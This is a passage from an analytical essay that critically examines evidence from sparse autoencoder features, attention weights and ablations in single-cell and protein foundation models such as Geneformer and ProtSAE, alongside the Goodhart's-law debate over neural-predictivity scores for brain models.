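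The exhaustive study used 20 cells per feature, down from 200. Kendiukhov suggests that this made small effects harder to detect and may help explain the lower average. But it could easily have raised the average instead, because estimates from 20 cells vary a lot. If removing a feature pushed a later feature up or down at random from cell to cell, the estimated effect size would pass the threshold of 0.5 in one direction or the other about 4% of the time with 20 cells, and practically never with 200. With some 4,000 features in each of the three later layers, this could add a few hundred false edges per source, minus those removed by the rule that most cells must agree on the sign. Such noise could not produce a hub with 2,000 edges, but it makes the median of 284 hard to interpret.

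### What might an unlabelled hub be?

Kendiukhov compares the missing labels to study bias in biology, where databases contain more about widely studied genes. On this view, some unlabelled hubs represent biology that nobody has catalogued. That is possible, but a hub could also be a technical artefact.

Removing a feature changes nothing in a cell where the feature is inactive, so a feature that is active in every cell has more chances to produce consistent effects. Kendiukhov set a minimum for how often a feature had to be active but no maximum. A feature that is always active might record how many genes are in a cell's list, where a gene ranks in it, or how a laboratory prepared its samples. Many later features would depend on it, but it would not appear in any pathway database.

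A label does not rule this out either. The fifth-largest hub is labelled "Herpes simplex infection", though nobody had infected these leukaemia cells with herpes. The label presumably comes from ordinary human genes that the database lists under that disease.

Another experiment in the study gives some reason to take unlabelled features seriously. Kendiukhov found 14 features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones. Half of them have no label, which is again close to the rate for all features. Kendiukhov amplified each feature fivefold in immature cells and checked whether Geneformer's output moved towards the expression pattern of mature cells. Amplifying any of the three features from the last layer had this effect in every cell tested, and two of those three have no label.

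The shifts were tiny, however, at 0.001 to 0.0025 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. Last-layer features also feed almost directly into the output, so it isn't surprising that amplifying a feature typical of mature cells makes the output slightly more typical of them. These results also don't concern the eight unlabelled hubs.

Three checks would help show whether an unlabelled hub reflects unknown biology. Researchers could test whether the hub has unusually many edges compared with other features that are active as often and as strongly. They could test whether its activity follows the number of genes detected in a cell. They could also train a second autoencoder from different starting weights and see whether the hub reappears. A hub that passed all three checks would be a good candidate for unknown biology. Until then, "unlabelled" means only that the hub's gene list didn't overlap enough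 with any set in three databases.

### The dispute over brain models

Critics in neuroscience have invoked Goodhart's law when arguing about a similar kind of selection. Researchers often judge a neural network as a model of the brain by how well it predicts recordings from real neurons. They give an animal and a network the same task or images, then use linear regression to predict each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the network's units. The correlation between predictions and recordings on new data is called the network's "neural predictivity".

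Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* that the field never agreed on what makes a brain model good. They say the field adopted predictivity as a proxy and then overfitted to it, which they call an instance of Goodhart's law. They begin with a failure in which the most predictive networks conflicted with key properties of the brain circuit.

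The circuit contains grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that help an animal track its position. Each one fires whenever the animal reaches a point on a regular triangular lattice covering the ground. Grid cells come in groups called modules, and the lattice spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Several papers had reported that networks develop grid cells when they learn path integration, working out position from one's own movements. Nayebi and colleagues (2021) then found that such networks predicted recordings from mice almost as well as recordings from other mice did.

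In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres, but few contained any units that resembled grid cells. Grids appeared mainly when the researchers made the networks report position in a code where each output unit responds to one spot and is suppressed in a ring around it. Even then, nearly all the networks had only one grid module, and the width of the spot determined the spacing of its grid. When the researchers made the output units more like real place cells, which vary in size and often respond to several spots, the networks tracked position just as well but the grids disappeared.

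The networks' resemblance to grid cells was supposed to show that the brain evolved grid cells for path integration. According to Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, researchers often tried different targets and settings until the result looked like grid cells. If so, the researchers produced the match themselves, as in the causal form of Goodhart's law, and it is no longer good evidence for the theory.

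The high predictivity scores need another explanation. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suggest that regression favours networks whose activity varies in many independent ways, because a regression with more varied ingredients can fit almost anything better. They measured this variety with the participation ratio:

```
participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)
```

Each λ is the variance of the network's activity along one independent direction. Two directions give a ratio of 2 if their variances are equal, and 100/82, or about 1.2, if one variance is nine times the other. Networks with higher ratios did get higher scores. The researchers warned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence, and they couldn't examine the original analysis because its code was not public. Schaeffer and colleagues later cited two other groups that had found a similar relationship, in monkey vision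 and human hearing.

If this explanation is right, predictivity was a weak proxy from the start, even for networks that nobody had selected. Showing a Goodhart effect in the strict sense would require evidence that predictivity once tracked similarity to the brain and stopped doing so as researchers optimized for it. The grid-cell case alone can't provide that evidence.

### Replies from the other side

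Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), who had built the grid-cell models, replied to the first critique in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that grids emerge exactly when their earlier theory predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the theory is about the choice of output code, and that even networks within the range it allows develop grids only occasionally. Both sides therefore accept that path integration alone is not enough to produce grids. They disagree about whether the extra conditions are reasonable assumptions about the brain or choices that build the grids into the model.

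Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) respond directly to the Goodhart charge in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*. Nayebi, whose result started the argument over predictivity, is a co-author. They point out that scores have levelled off or even fallen, whereas they might have climbed steadily if researchers were gaming them. The largest gains came from real advances in AI, such as deeper networks and better training objectives. They add that different measures of similarity, including some that involve no fitting, mostly rank models the same way.

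The levelling-off is weaker evidence than it sounds. It suggests that the score is hard to raise, but such a score can still measure the wrong thing. The agreement between measures is more persuasive, provided they don't share a bias.

Feather and colleagues also deny that dimensionality explains the scores. They point to a simple recurrent network that predicts mouse recordings well despite a low participation ratio. One exception does not rule out a trend, but they also cite studies of human vision and hearing. Both sides cite work on hearing by Tuckute and colleagues but draw opposite conclusions from it.

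Feather and colleagues propose comparing each model with a ceiling, which is how well one animal's brain predicts another's. A model passes if it is as similar to the animals as they are to one another. This would prevent researchers from praising a score of 0.6 when another animal scores 0.9. But it would not have caught the grid-cell failure. The networks lack the multiple modules of the rodent entorhinal cortex, yet Feather and colleagues list that area among those where models come close to the ceiling.

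The linear mapping may be part of the problem. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) describes concerns that linear regression is flexible enough to make the wrong mechanism fit, and proposes mappings based on how one animal's responses relate to another's. The content of the recordings also matters. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) found that a good part of the predictivity score on a standard set of monkey recordings came from the backgrounds of the images, not from the objects. Feather and colleagues reply that this brain area encodes more than object categories, so a good model should predict responses to backgrounds too. That is a fair defence of the score as a measure of how well a model predicts the area's responses, but it doesn't support the claim that a high-scoring network recognises objects as monkeys do.

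### Pushing the score directly

A more direct way to study Goodhart's law is to optimise a proxy on purpose and see what happens to the goal. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) did this by adjusting artificial data to become more similar to neural recordings, and checking whether the data came to encode the variables relevant to the animal's task. With some similarity measures, the score approached its maximum of 1 before the data encoded those variables as the neurons did. Researchers who choose among a few dozen trained networks optimise the score much less, so this result shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

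*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that closely resembles the extremal form. Researchers had used networks that predict the responses of visual neurons well to design new images meant to drive those neurons. Some of the networks succeeded, but others failed even though they also predicted well.

Suppose a neuron responds only to property A of an image, with a weight of 1. Property A varies a lot among natural images (variance 1), while property B hardly varies (variance 0.0001). A regression that wrongly gives B a weight of 2 adds only 2² × 0.0001 = 0.0004 to its mean squared error, too little to notice. But someone who designs an image by following the weights will change B twice as much as A. The resulting image is unnatural, and most of the change has no effect on the neuron. In real networks,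 high-frequency detail behaves like B.

Biological labels could fail in the same way. A label might describe a feature well on ordinary cells but be useless for predicting what happens when researchers amplify the feature far beyond its normal range.

### Training features to match

Selecting features for their labels leaves the features themselves unchanged. ProtSAE, the protein autoencoder by Liu and colleagues mentioned earlier, goes further and makes agreement with annotations part of the training. It reserves one feature for each chosen biological concept and leaves the rest free. Its loss has three parts, which count equally:

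```
loss = error in reconstructing the activations
     + error in predicting each protein's annotations
     + penalty for breaking known relations between concepts
```

The last term uses relations from Gene Ontology, such as the fact that every case of "binding" is also a case of "molecular function".

Two details of the design suggest that the directions that best match the labels differ from those that best reconstruct the activations. First, the annotations and the known relations between concepts determine the direction to which each reserved feature responds, and the reconstruction error can change only its scale. When Liu and colleagues let the reconstruction error change the direction too, reconstruction improved slightly but the features became much worse at predicting annotations. Second, the autoencoder tended to make little use of the reserved features and reconstruct the activations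 from the free ones, so they raised each reserved feature to at least the average level of the active free features whenever the program predicted that its concept was present.

The result agrees well with the annotations. Liu and colleagues trained ProtSAE on the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 and used it to predict Gene Ontology terms for new proteins. ProtSAE's average AUROC was 0.797, against 0.565 for the best ordinary autoencoder. But the ordinary autoencoder found its features without labels, so a fairer comparison is a linear probe trained on the same annotations and applied directly to ESM-2's activations. The probe's average AUROC was 0.751, and it did better than ProtSAE on the area under the precision-recall curve (0.522 against 0.487).

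ProtSAE was tested on new proteins, so it hadn't simply memorised its training examples. If ESM-2's activations had contained no information about a concept, the feature reserved for that concept would have failed on these proteins. The test can therefore show that the information is present, but not that ESM-2 itself represents the concept as a separate direction, because ProtSAE's training would have given the concept its own feature either way. A match in an ordinary autoencoder does provide some evidence of a separate direction, because its training doesn't specify which concepts to find.

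Similarly, if somebody trained a Geneformer feature to respond to the genes in a mitosis set, CDK1 and AURKB would probably be among its top genes. An enrichment test against that set would give a tiny p-value, which would measure how well the training had worked. Testing the feature against KEGG or Reactome instead would help little because the databases overlap so much.

Annotation-guided training still makes sense for someone who wants a reliable detector for zinc-binding sites, or a way to steer a model towards a certain kind of protein. Liu and colleagues tested steering on seven concepts. They hid half of the amino acids in a sequence and had ESM-2 fill them in, with and without a boost to the relevant feature. With the boost, the predicted structures were more similar to those of natural proteins that have the target annotation. Structural similarity was not part of the training loss,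 so this result depends less on the labels than the AUROC does.

Researchers who want to use a label as evidence have to keep it out of the training. They could withhold a whole branch of Gene Ontology and then check whether the free features match that branch better than an ordinary autoencoder's features do. They would need to withhold a whole branch because a single term would share most of its proteins with its neighbours. They could also test the features against laboratory measurements that did not inform the annotations, such as those from deep mutational scanning.

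## Does the model use the features that match known biology?

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change something inside the network and measure the effect on its output. The largest set of tests for single-cell models concerns the claim that attention weights show which genes regulate which others.

### Attention weights as a regulatory network

Geneformer's documentation describes the model as "encoding network hierarchy in the attention weights" without using labels. Kendiukhov tested this idea on Geneformer and scGPT in 37 analyses.

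Geneformer's attention weights match known biology. Kendiukhov used the weights from the 18 attention heads in each layer of the 316-million-parameter model to rank pairs of genes, then compared the rankings with databases. At layer 15, pairs that TRRUST lists as a transcription factor and its target tended to rank above other pairs, with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.649 when pairs were ranked by the correlation between the two genes' expression. Physical interactions between proteins were easiest to find at layer 0, with an AUROC of 0.640. Taken alone, these results could suggest that Geneformer represents protein interactions first and gene regulation later.

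Kendiukhov then checked the attention weights against other researchers' CRISPRi experiments on K562 cells. For each of 280 knockdowns, he ranked about 2,000 genes by the attention weight between each gene and the silenced one, and calculated how well the ranking picked out the genes whose expression changed. He had chosen layer 13 beforehand, using data from brain cells, to avoid picking whichever layer did best on this test.

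Attention scored an AUROC of 0.704 and correlation 0.703. Each ranks a gene that changed above one that didn't about 70% of the time, so both look useful. Kendiukhov ran five families of tests to find out where this success comes from: comparing attention with simple baselines, checking whether it adds anything to them, correcting for the expression of individual genes, switching off attention heads, and repeating the analysis in other cells.

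### Simple properties of genes do better

The baselines use each gene's average expression, variance, and dropout rate in undisturbed cells. The dropout rate is the share of cells in which sequencing finds no RNA from the gene. Ranking genes by variance alone gave an AUROC of 0.881. This ranking is the same whichever gene the researchers turn down, so it contains no information about which gene regulates which.

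Suppose 50 of the 2,000 genes respond to almost every knockdown, perhaps because they respond to stress. A list that ranks those 50 first would score well every time. Changes are also easier to detect in highly expressed genes, because sequencing counts more of their RNA. If attention weights are simply larger for genes like these, they will score well without reflecting any regulation.

| Ranking or prediction based on | K562 | RPE1 (cells from the retina) |
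|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Average expression | 0.84 | 0.851 |
| Dropout rate | 0.81 | 0.797 |
| All three gene properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The attention scores come from layer 13 in K562 and layer 15 in RPE1. The K562 scores for single-gene properties come from a smaller set of 151 knockdowns.

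Attention could predict responses less well than variance and still contain information that variance lacks. To test this, Kendiukhov trained a logistic regression, which combines several measurements into one probability, on 559,720 examples, each pairing a knockdown with a gene that might respond to it. On knockdowns that were not in the training data, the three gene properties scored 0.895, and adding attention made no difference. A more flexible method and a test on new genes led to the same conclusion.

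This is good evidence that attention weights add little to predictions of what a knockdown will do. It is weaker evidence about gene regulation, because Kendiukhov counts only 14 transcription factors among the 280 silenced genes. The other 266 have no direct targets of the kind TRRUST records, so even a perfect list of such targets would have helped little with them. The 14 showed the same pattern, but they are a small sample. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the evaluation has no decisive positive control, meaning a case where a method has found real regulation and the tests confirm it.

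### Two ways of controlling for expression

Two results in the third family of tests seem to conflict. Attention kept 97% of its match with TRRUST after one correction for expression, but lost about 76% of it after another. Kendiukhov calls both corrections "expression residualisation" in the main paper, although they correct for different things.

When Kendiukhov controlled for the correlation between the two genes in each pair, the association between attention and TRRUST membership kept 97% of its size, falling only from 0.363 to 0.353. Attention therefore reflects more than the gene correlations in these cells.

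Controlling for the expression of each gene separately lowered attention's AUROC for TRRUST pairs from 0.66 to 0.54, which removed about 76% of its advantage over chance. The same correction removed only about 9% of correlation's advantage.

Both results can be true. Suppose the attention weight between two genes is large whenever the second gene is highly expressed, and TRRUST mostly lists highly expressed targets. The weights would then match TRRUST even if they paired every target with the wrong transcription factor. Controlling for expression level would remove this match, but controlling for the correlation between the genes would not.

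A shuffling test supports this explanation. Kendiukhov rearranged the pairs in TRRUST without changing how many times each gene appears. Attention still scored 0.63 on the rearranged pairs, compared with 0.66 on the real ones.

These results suggest that the properties of individual genes are a more important rival explanation than co-expression, which the paper's title says attention captures. Kendiukhov makes the same point in the supplement. A null model for attention therefore has to reproduce how strongly each gene varies, as well as which genes vary together.

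Another of these tests is harder to interpret. Kendiukhov matched each gene that changed after a knockdown with five that had similar expression but didn't change. Attention still scored 0.609 on these matched genes, yet adding it to the gene properties again gave no improvement. If the matching had worked perfectly, the gene properties would have been useless for telling the genes apart, and adding attention should have helped.

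The matching may have been loose. If each gene that changed had five different comparison genes, changed genes would make up 16.7% of the sample. They made up 26.5%, which means many comparison genes must have been used more than once. Attention may also rank genes usefully within each knockdown while its overall level varies between knockdowns. A regression that pools all the knockdowns could miss that benefit.

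### Results that favour attention

In RPE1 cells, attention scored higher than correlation, at 0.747 to 0.658 over 1,167 knockdowns. Kendiukhov attributes this to attention being a better proxy for the gene properties. Two results support this explanation. Adding attention to those properties improved the prediction by only 0.0001, and correcting for the properties removed about 88% of attention's match with TRRUST.

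Attention's advantage over correlation also depends on which genes are included. Kendiukhov repeated the RPE1 comparison with only the 2,000 most variable genes, which left 418 knockdowns. Attention was 0.168 ahead of correlation with this shorter list but 0.024 behind with all 3,309 genes, apparently for the same 418 knockdowns.

Other experiments gave mixed results. At layer 15 in K562, attention beat correlation by 0.04. In another K562 dataset, where Kendiukhov says researchers switched genes on, attention did worse than correlation (0.55 against 0.65). The comparisons in neurons and T cells included only seven knockdowns each, too few to be conclusive.

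Some individual transcription factors look more promising. For seven of the 18 that Kendiukhov could evaluate in immune tissue, the AUROC was reliably above 0.5. But ten of the 18 have only one known target in the data, and three have two. LEF1's score of 0.997 depends only on the rank of one gene among about 2,000. The best evidence comes from GATA1 (0.842 with 18 targets), PPARG (0.900 with ten) and EGR1 (0.852 with nine).

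Even these scores may not reflect how Geneformer works. The supplement describes them as attention-based in one place but lists their analysis as correlation-based in another. GATA1 also switches on genes in developing red blood cells, so its targets would tend to be active in the same cells as GATA1. A method that detected only co-expression could therefore find them.

Averaging attention scores over many kinds of cell could hide regulation that occurs in only one of them, so Kendiukhov grouped similar brain cells and calculated the scores within each group. At layer 13, where the match with TRRUST was strongest, the AUROC stayed at 0.694. The largest gain was at layer 8, from 0.529 to 0.590.

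An attention weight also measures only how much one gene's vector draws from another's, not what it draws. Kendiukhov therefore compared the vectors that attention produces for each gene. The similarity between these vectors predicted knockdown responses worse than the weights did, with an AUROC of at most 0.587. Attention is only part of the network, so Geneformer might still represent regulation elsewhere.

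### Switching off the heads that match

All these tests concern what attention weights reveal about cells. Only the ablations address whether Geneformer itself uses the heads that match known regulation.

Kendiukhov ranked all 324 heads by how well they matched TRRUST, switched off the best matches, and recalculated the AUROC for the 280 knockdowns. He also switched off random heads and some feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process each gene's vector separately after attention has combined the vectors.

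| What was switched off | Drop in AUROC | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 best-matching heads | 0.0000 | 0.94 |
| 20 best-matching heads | 0.0003 | 0.60 |
| 50 best-matching heads | 0.0021 | 0.10 |
| 10 random heads | 0.0029 | 0.009 |
| 20 random heads | 0.0071 | below 0.00000001 |
| 50 random heads | 0.0002 | 0.35 |
| All 18 heads in layer 14 | exactly 0 | none given |
| Feed-forward blocks in layers 13–15 | exactly 0 | none given |
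| Feed-forward block in layer 8 | 0.0053 | below 0.0001 |

Switching off the 20 best-matching heads had almost no effect, while switching off 20 random heads lowered the score from 0.704 to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less causally important than random ones.

The results for random heads only weakly support this conclusion. Switching off 50 random heads lowered the score by only 0.0002, less than switching off the 50 best-matching heads did. The result for 20 random heads may therefore depend on which heads were chosen. Even the drop from those 20 is less than 4% of attention's advantage over chance.

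### Could the ablations have changed the score?

The zeros in the table are a more serious problem. Switching off every head in a layer would normally change later activations at least slightly, so a change of exactly zero in the score suggests that the ablation could not affect it.

Each layer of a transformer works on the output of the layer before it, so later layers can't affect a score computed from an earlier layer's attention weights. Switching off the feed-forward block in layer 8 changed the score, so the weights must have come from a later layer. Switching off the blocks in layers 13 to 15 had no effect. Since a layer's feed-forward block comes after its attention, the weights must have come from layer 13 or earlier. With nothing switched off, the score was 0.704, the same as for layer 13, which was Kendiukhov's main layer throughout. The weights therefore almost certainly came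 from layer 13.

If so, the result for layer 14 was inevitable, and the results for the best-matching heads were partly inevitable too. The match with TRRUST is strongest at layers 15 and 16, so many of the best-matching heads probably come after layer 13, where they could not have affected the score. Kendiukhov also ranked the heads in a second way, favouring those in the layers that best predicted knockdown responses. Switching off the top five or ten changed the score by exactly zero, as expected if they were all in late layers.

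Random heads are spread over the whole network, so about 16 of 20 would be in layer 13 or earlier, where they could affect the score. This difference in position could make random heads look more important even if Geneformer relied more on the best-matching ones.

The AUROC is also a poor measure of whether Geneformer uses a head. It measures how well attention weights predict the results of CRISPRi experiments, but Geneformer's task is to predict hidden genes. Geneformer could become much worse at that task without any change in the AUROC.

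Kendiukhov did measure the effect on Geneformer's output, to check that the interventions had done something. In this experiment he made the selected heads draw equally from all genes. Doing this to the ten best-matching heads changed the output about 23 times as much as doing it to ten random heads. This is more direct evidence than the AUROC about whether Geneformer uses the best-matching heads, and unlike the AUROC, it suggests that Geneformer does. It doesn't settle the question, because late heads have a shorter path to the output and a large change in output need not make the predictions worse.

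Comparing heads within the same layer controls for their position in the model. *Interpreting Attention Mechanisms in Genomic Transformer Models* makes this comparison in scGPT and two DNA sequence models, DNABERT and Nucleotide Transformer. Heads strongly associated with biological features were more important for task performance than uninformative heads in the same layers. So a match with known biology can be evidence of what a model uses, although this result may not hold for Geneformer.

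Redundancy also makes null results harder to interpret, because a component can matter a great deal even if removing it alone has little effect. If two heads carry the same information, switching off either one may change nothing, even though switching off both does serious damage. In scGPT, Kendiukhov compared the total effect of an intervention with the sum of the effects through individual components, and the median gap was at least 73% of the total effect.

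A better experiment would hide the known targets of transcription factors and measure how much worse Geneformer predicts them without the best-matching heads. It would then repeat the measurement after removing many random sets of heads from the same layers instead. If removing the best-matching heads hurt prediction no more than removing the random sets, Kendiukhov's conclusion would be much more secure.

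### Switching off features

In the atlas study, Kendiukhov ablated 50 SAE features at Geneformer's layer 11, all of them richly annotated. He removed one at a time in 200 cells and measured the change in Geneformer's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. For each feature, he compared the genes that belong to its biological label with all the others:

```
specificity = |average change at labelled genes|
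              / |average change at other genes|
```

The median specificity was 2.36. Of the 50 features, 30 had a specificity above 2 and six had one above 10. When Kendiukhov ran the same test on layer 7 of scGPT, the median was 0.98 and no feature exceeded 2.

Kendiukhov suggests that the scGPT result comes from the model's input. He hadn't kept the cells' expression values when he recorded the activations, so he gave every gene a value of 1 for the ablations. The explanation is plausible, since scGPT normally receives a different value for each gene and these inputs were unlike any real cell. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that scGPT's features lack specificity, but the Geneformer result still has not been replicated in a second model.

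### Is the specificity built into the labels?

The way features get their labels would produce much of the specificity in the Geneformer result even if the network did not use a mitosis feature for mitosis genes. The result is therefore weaker evidence of that use than it appears.

The autoencoder processes each gene's vector separately, so removing a feature directly changes only the vectors of genes on which it is active. Since the feature's label comes from its top 20 genes, removing the feature tends to change the vectors of labelled genes most. Each layer adds to a gene's vector and passes it on, so a change to AURKB's vector at layer 11 can reach the output for AURKB even if no later layer uses it.

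Suppose a feature is active on 60% of its labelled genes and 20% of the others. Removing it lowers the logit by 0.1 on genes where it is active and has no effect on the rest. The average change is −0.06 for the labelled genes and −0.02 for the others, so the specificity is 3, which is higher than the real median. Yet the feature has the same effect on every gene where it is active, and the network doesn't use it to predict one gene from another.

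The labelling should lead us to expect a ratio above 1, though it doesn't guarantee one, because a database label can cover many genes on which the feature is inactive. The scGPT result doesn't count against this, since the features may no longer have been active on their labelled genes once every expression value was set to 1.

The largest ratios also depend on how Kendiukhov averaged the changes. If removing a feature raises the logits of some unlabelled genes and lowers those of others, the changes cancel out and the ratio's denominator becomes very small. The most specific feature, F2035, has a ratio of 114.5. Removing it changed the logits of labelled genes by an average of −0.208 and those of other genes by an average of +0.002. The second average could mean that other genes were hardly affected, or that large changes cancelled out.

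Feature F1023, labelled "mitotic spindle microtubules", had a much larger effect. Removing it changed the logits by −2.799 at labelled genes and −0.367 elsewhere. But its ratio is only 7.6, so ranking features by specificity puts it well below F2035. F1023 alone accounts for nearly half of the average change at labelled genes across all 50 features. Removing F4516, which has the same label, raised the logits at labelled genes by 0.672, so the label doesn't show whether removing a feature will raise or lower them.

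Kendiukhov removed each chosen feature by replacing the original vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction minus that feature. At layer 11, the reconstruction misses 18.4% of the variance. Unless the comparison run used the same reconstruction, part of the measured change comes from reconstruction error and not from removing the feature.

Kendiukhov contrasts these results with the null results for attention heads and infers that Geneformer's biological computations are in its features, not in individual heads or layers. But the feature ablations measured changes in Geneformer's output, while the head ablations measured how well attention weights predict knockdowns. When Kendiukhov measured the output, ablating the best-matching heads had a large effect too.

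*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports a different kind of intervention on features from scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer. Changing selected features reduced unwanted technical effects while preserving the main biological signal in the models' outputs. This is better evidence that features can influence a model predictably, because the effect extends beyond the genes used to label the feature. But it doesn't show that the model relies on those features when it predicts hidden genes.

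Researchers could test that for F1573, the mitosis feature, by hiding AURKB from Geneformer, removing F1573 from the vectors of the other genes, and measuring how much worse the prediction of AURKB becomes. They would repeat this with a hidden gene that is about as common but unrelated to mitosis. As a control, they would remove other features that are about as active on the same genes but have different labels. If removing F1573 worsened the prediction of AURKB much more than removing the control features did, and had little effect on the prediction of the unrelated gene, Geneformer would be using F1573 to predict one mitosis gene from others.

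## Does the model's circuit correspond to what happens in cells?

If the AURKB test succeeded, it would show that Geneformer uses F1573 to predict one mitosis gene from others. That would be a finding only about the model, because the experiment removes the feature and measures how other values inside the model change. The only cells involved are those whose profiles were recorded earlier.

In the earlier example with invented genes A and B, a network that predicts B from A would change its prediction if its feature for A were removed, whichever gene regulates the other. But silencing A in the cells would lower B only if A switches on B.

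Wording can easily blur this distinction. In the exhaustive study, Kendiukhov writes that late-layer features "causally push cells toward maturity", but he had only amplified features in Geneformer, which did not change any actual cells. He is more careful in the published version of the circuit-tracing study, from June 2026, where he separates "model-internal causality" from "biological causality" and checks how well the first predicts the second.

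### Turning down 100 genes

Checking a circuit against what happens in cells requires experiments that changed the cells. For the feature atlas, Kendiukhov used CRISPRi data from K562 cells in which other researchers had reduced the expression of one gene at a time. He ran the unmodified Geneformer on profiles of the altered cells.

1. He chose 100 of the silenced genes. Of these, 48 were transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST, and 52 were other genes.
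2. For each silenced gene, he ran 20 cells through Geneformer and used the autoencoder to score the features at layer 11.
3. He compared each feature's activity in those cells with its activity at 100,000 gene positions from untreated cells. A feature "responded" if the difference was significant after correction for multiple tests and the effect size was above 0.5.
4. For each of the 48 transcription factors, he tested whether the top genes of the responding features included more of its known targets than chance would give.

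At least one feature responded in 92 of the 100 cases, and the average was 2.54 out of nearly 4,600. But only three of the 48 transcription factors (MAX, PHB2 and SRF) changed features that matched their known targets. That is 6.2%, below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the threshold for success. He concludes that Geneformer represents that a cell's state has shifted, but not which targets should change.

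The first half of that conclusion needs a control. Each cell supplies about 2,000 gene positions, and positions from the same cell share that cell's peculiarities. If a group of 20 treated cells happened to include more dividing cells than usual, a division feature could respond even if the silenced gene had nothing to do with division. Running the same test on groups of 20 untreated cells would show how often this happens. Kendiukhov reports no such comparison, so the 92% may overstate how well Geneformer detects a knockdown.

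The second half rests on a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for three out of 48 runs from about 1% to 17%, which excludes the 30% target but not chance. At a 5% false-positive rate, an average of 2.4 of the 48 transcription factors would pass even if Geneformer represented no regulation. Fewer would pass by chance under Fisher's test when the target lists are short. Testing each factor's responding features against another factor's targets, such as MAX's against SRF's, would give the real chance rate.

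### Did more tissues help?

K562 is a single leukaemia cell line, so an autoencoder trained on it might miss features for regulators that matter in other cells. Kendiukhov therefore repeated the test with his autoencoders trained on several tissues.

| Autoencoder's training cells | Layer | Transcription factors that passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562 only | 11 | 3 of 48 (6%) | 1% to 17% |
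| K562 and other tissues | 0 | 0 of 48 (0%) | 0% to 7% |
| K562 and other tissues | 5 | 4 of 48 (8%) | 2% to 20% |
| K562 and other tissues | 11 | 5 of 48 (10%) | 3% to 23% |
| K562 and other tissues | 17 | 1 of 48 (2%) | 0% to 11% |

The rise from three to five transcription factors at layer 11 is not evidence of an improvement. The intervals overlap almost entirely, and no transcription factor passed with both autoencoders. ATF5, BRCA1, GATA1, RBMX and NFRKB passed only with the new one, and MAX, PHB2 and SRF only with the old one. If each of these eight changes had been a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as five to three would occur 73% of the time.

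The autoencoder trained only on K562 cells missed GATA1, which the better autoencoder found. Even so, one could easily explain the new result by arguing that GATA1 is the regulator that matters most in K562 cells, since they partly resemble the developing red blood cells in which it works.

Kendiukhov agrees that the gains look random, and infers that the limitation must lie in Geneformer, not the autoencoder. That doesn't follow, because he changed only the autoencoder's training data. The autoencoder's design, the 20 cells per gene and the TRRUST target lists all stayed the same, and any of them could be responsible. A useful check would be to skip Geneformer and apply step 4 directly to the genes whose RNA changed in the CRISPRi data. If only a few of the 48 transcription factors passed, the test would be too weak to show what Geneformer has learned.

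### Labels without the response

Many features in the same layer, layer 11, can be given biological labels. Of the layer's features, 56.2% match at least one database, and 64.5% have a transcription factor among their top 20 genes. In 112 cases, a feature's top genes are enriched for the targets of a particular transcription factor in TRRUST, the database also used as the reference for the knockdown test.

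If a feature of this kind represented a transcription factor's control over its targets, turning down the factor should change the feature. For 45 of the 48 factors tested, no feature that responded matched the factor's known targets. This is the clearest case of features matching known biology but failing a test of cell mechanism. Labeling a feature requires only a list of genes that belong together, and a factor's targets can be active together for reasons that don't depend on the factor, such as their role in cell division.

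The knockdown test's failure is less conclusive than the label test's success, because the knockdown test had 48 chances to find a match and the label test had tens of thousands. Still, a reader who saw only the labels would have expected a very different result from the knockdowns.

### Guessing that a gene will go down

The traced circuits make a more specific prediction that CRISPRi can test. If removing feature X lowers feature Y, then turning down one of X's top genes should lower the expression of Y's top genes. In the preprint, Kendiukhov converted the circuit edges into gene pairs this way and compared them with the K562 knockdowns. The circuits predicted the right direction for 56.4% of 282,250 pairs, which covered 599 silenced genes.

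The preprint compares this with 50%, which is the wrong baseline. In the published version, Kendiukhov points out that about 85% of the predictions are "down", and that 53% to 59% of the observed changes are also down, depending on the dataset. Two unrelated lists with these proportions would agree more than half the time. With 56% of genes going down, for example:

```
expected agreement = P(predicted down) × P(goes down)
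                   + P(predicted up) × P(goes up)
                   = 0.85 × 0.56 + 0.15 × 0.44
                   ≈ 0.54
```

Always guessing "down" would score 53% to 59%, so 56.4% is unremarkable. After Kendiukhov corrected for this bias, the circuits beat the expected agreement by 0.03 percentage points in K562 cells and 0.35 in RPE1 cells. Among 282,250 pairs, 0.03 points would be about 85 extra correct answers.

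Other measures in the preprint show no better match. Edge strength had a correlation of only 0.038 with the size of the target gene's response. For 36 of the 599 silenced genes, the predicted targets included significantly more responsive genes than expected (at the 5% level), but about 30 such results would occur by chance.

In the published version, Kendiukhov added the label-shuffling control that the preprint lacked. Depending on the model and cells, between 51% and 69% of edges join features with a shared label, compared with 9% to 23% after shuffling. So the overlap doesn't come only from the way the databases are organised. The shuffle didn't match features by their number of labels, which favours the richly labelled source features he had chosen. But when he traced 20 randomly chosen features instead, the share of edges joining features with a shared label was 21.5% in one sample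 and 26.3% in another, still 2.5 to 3.1 times the chance rate.

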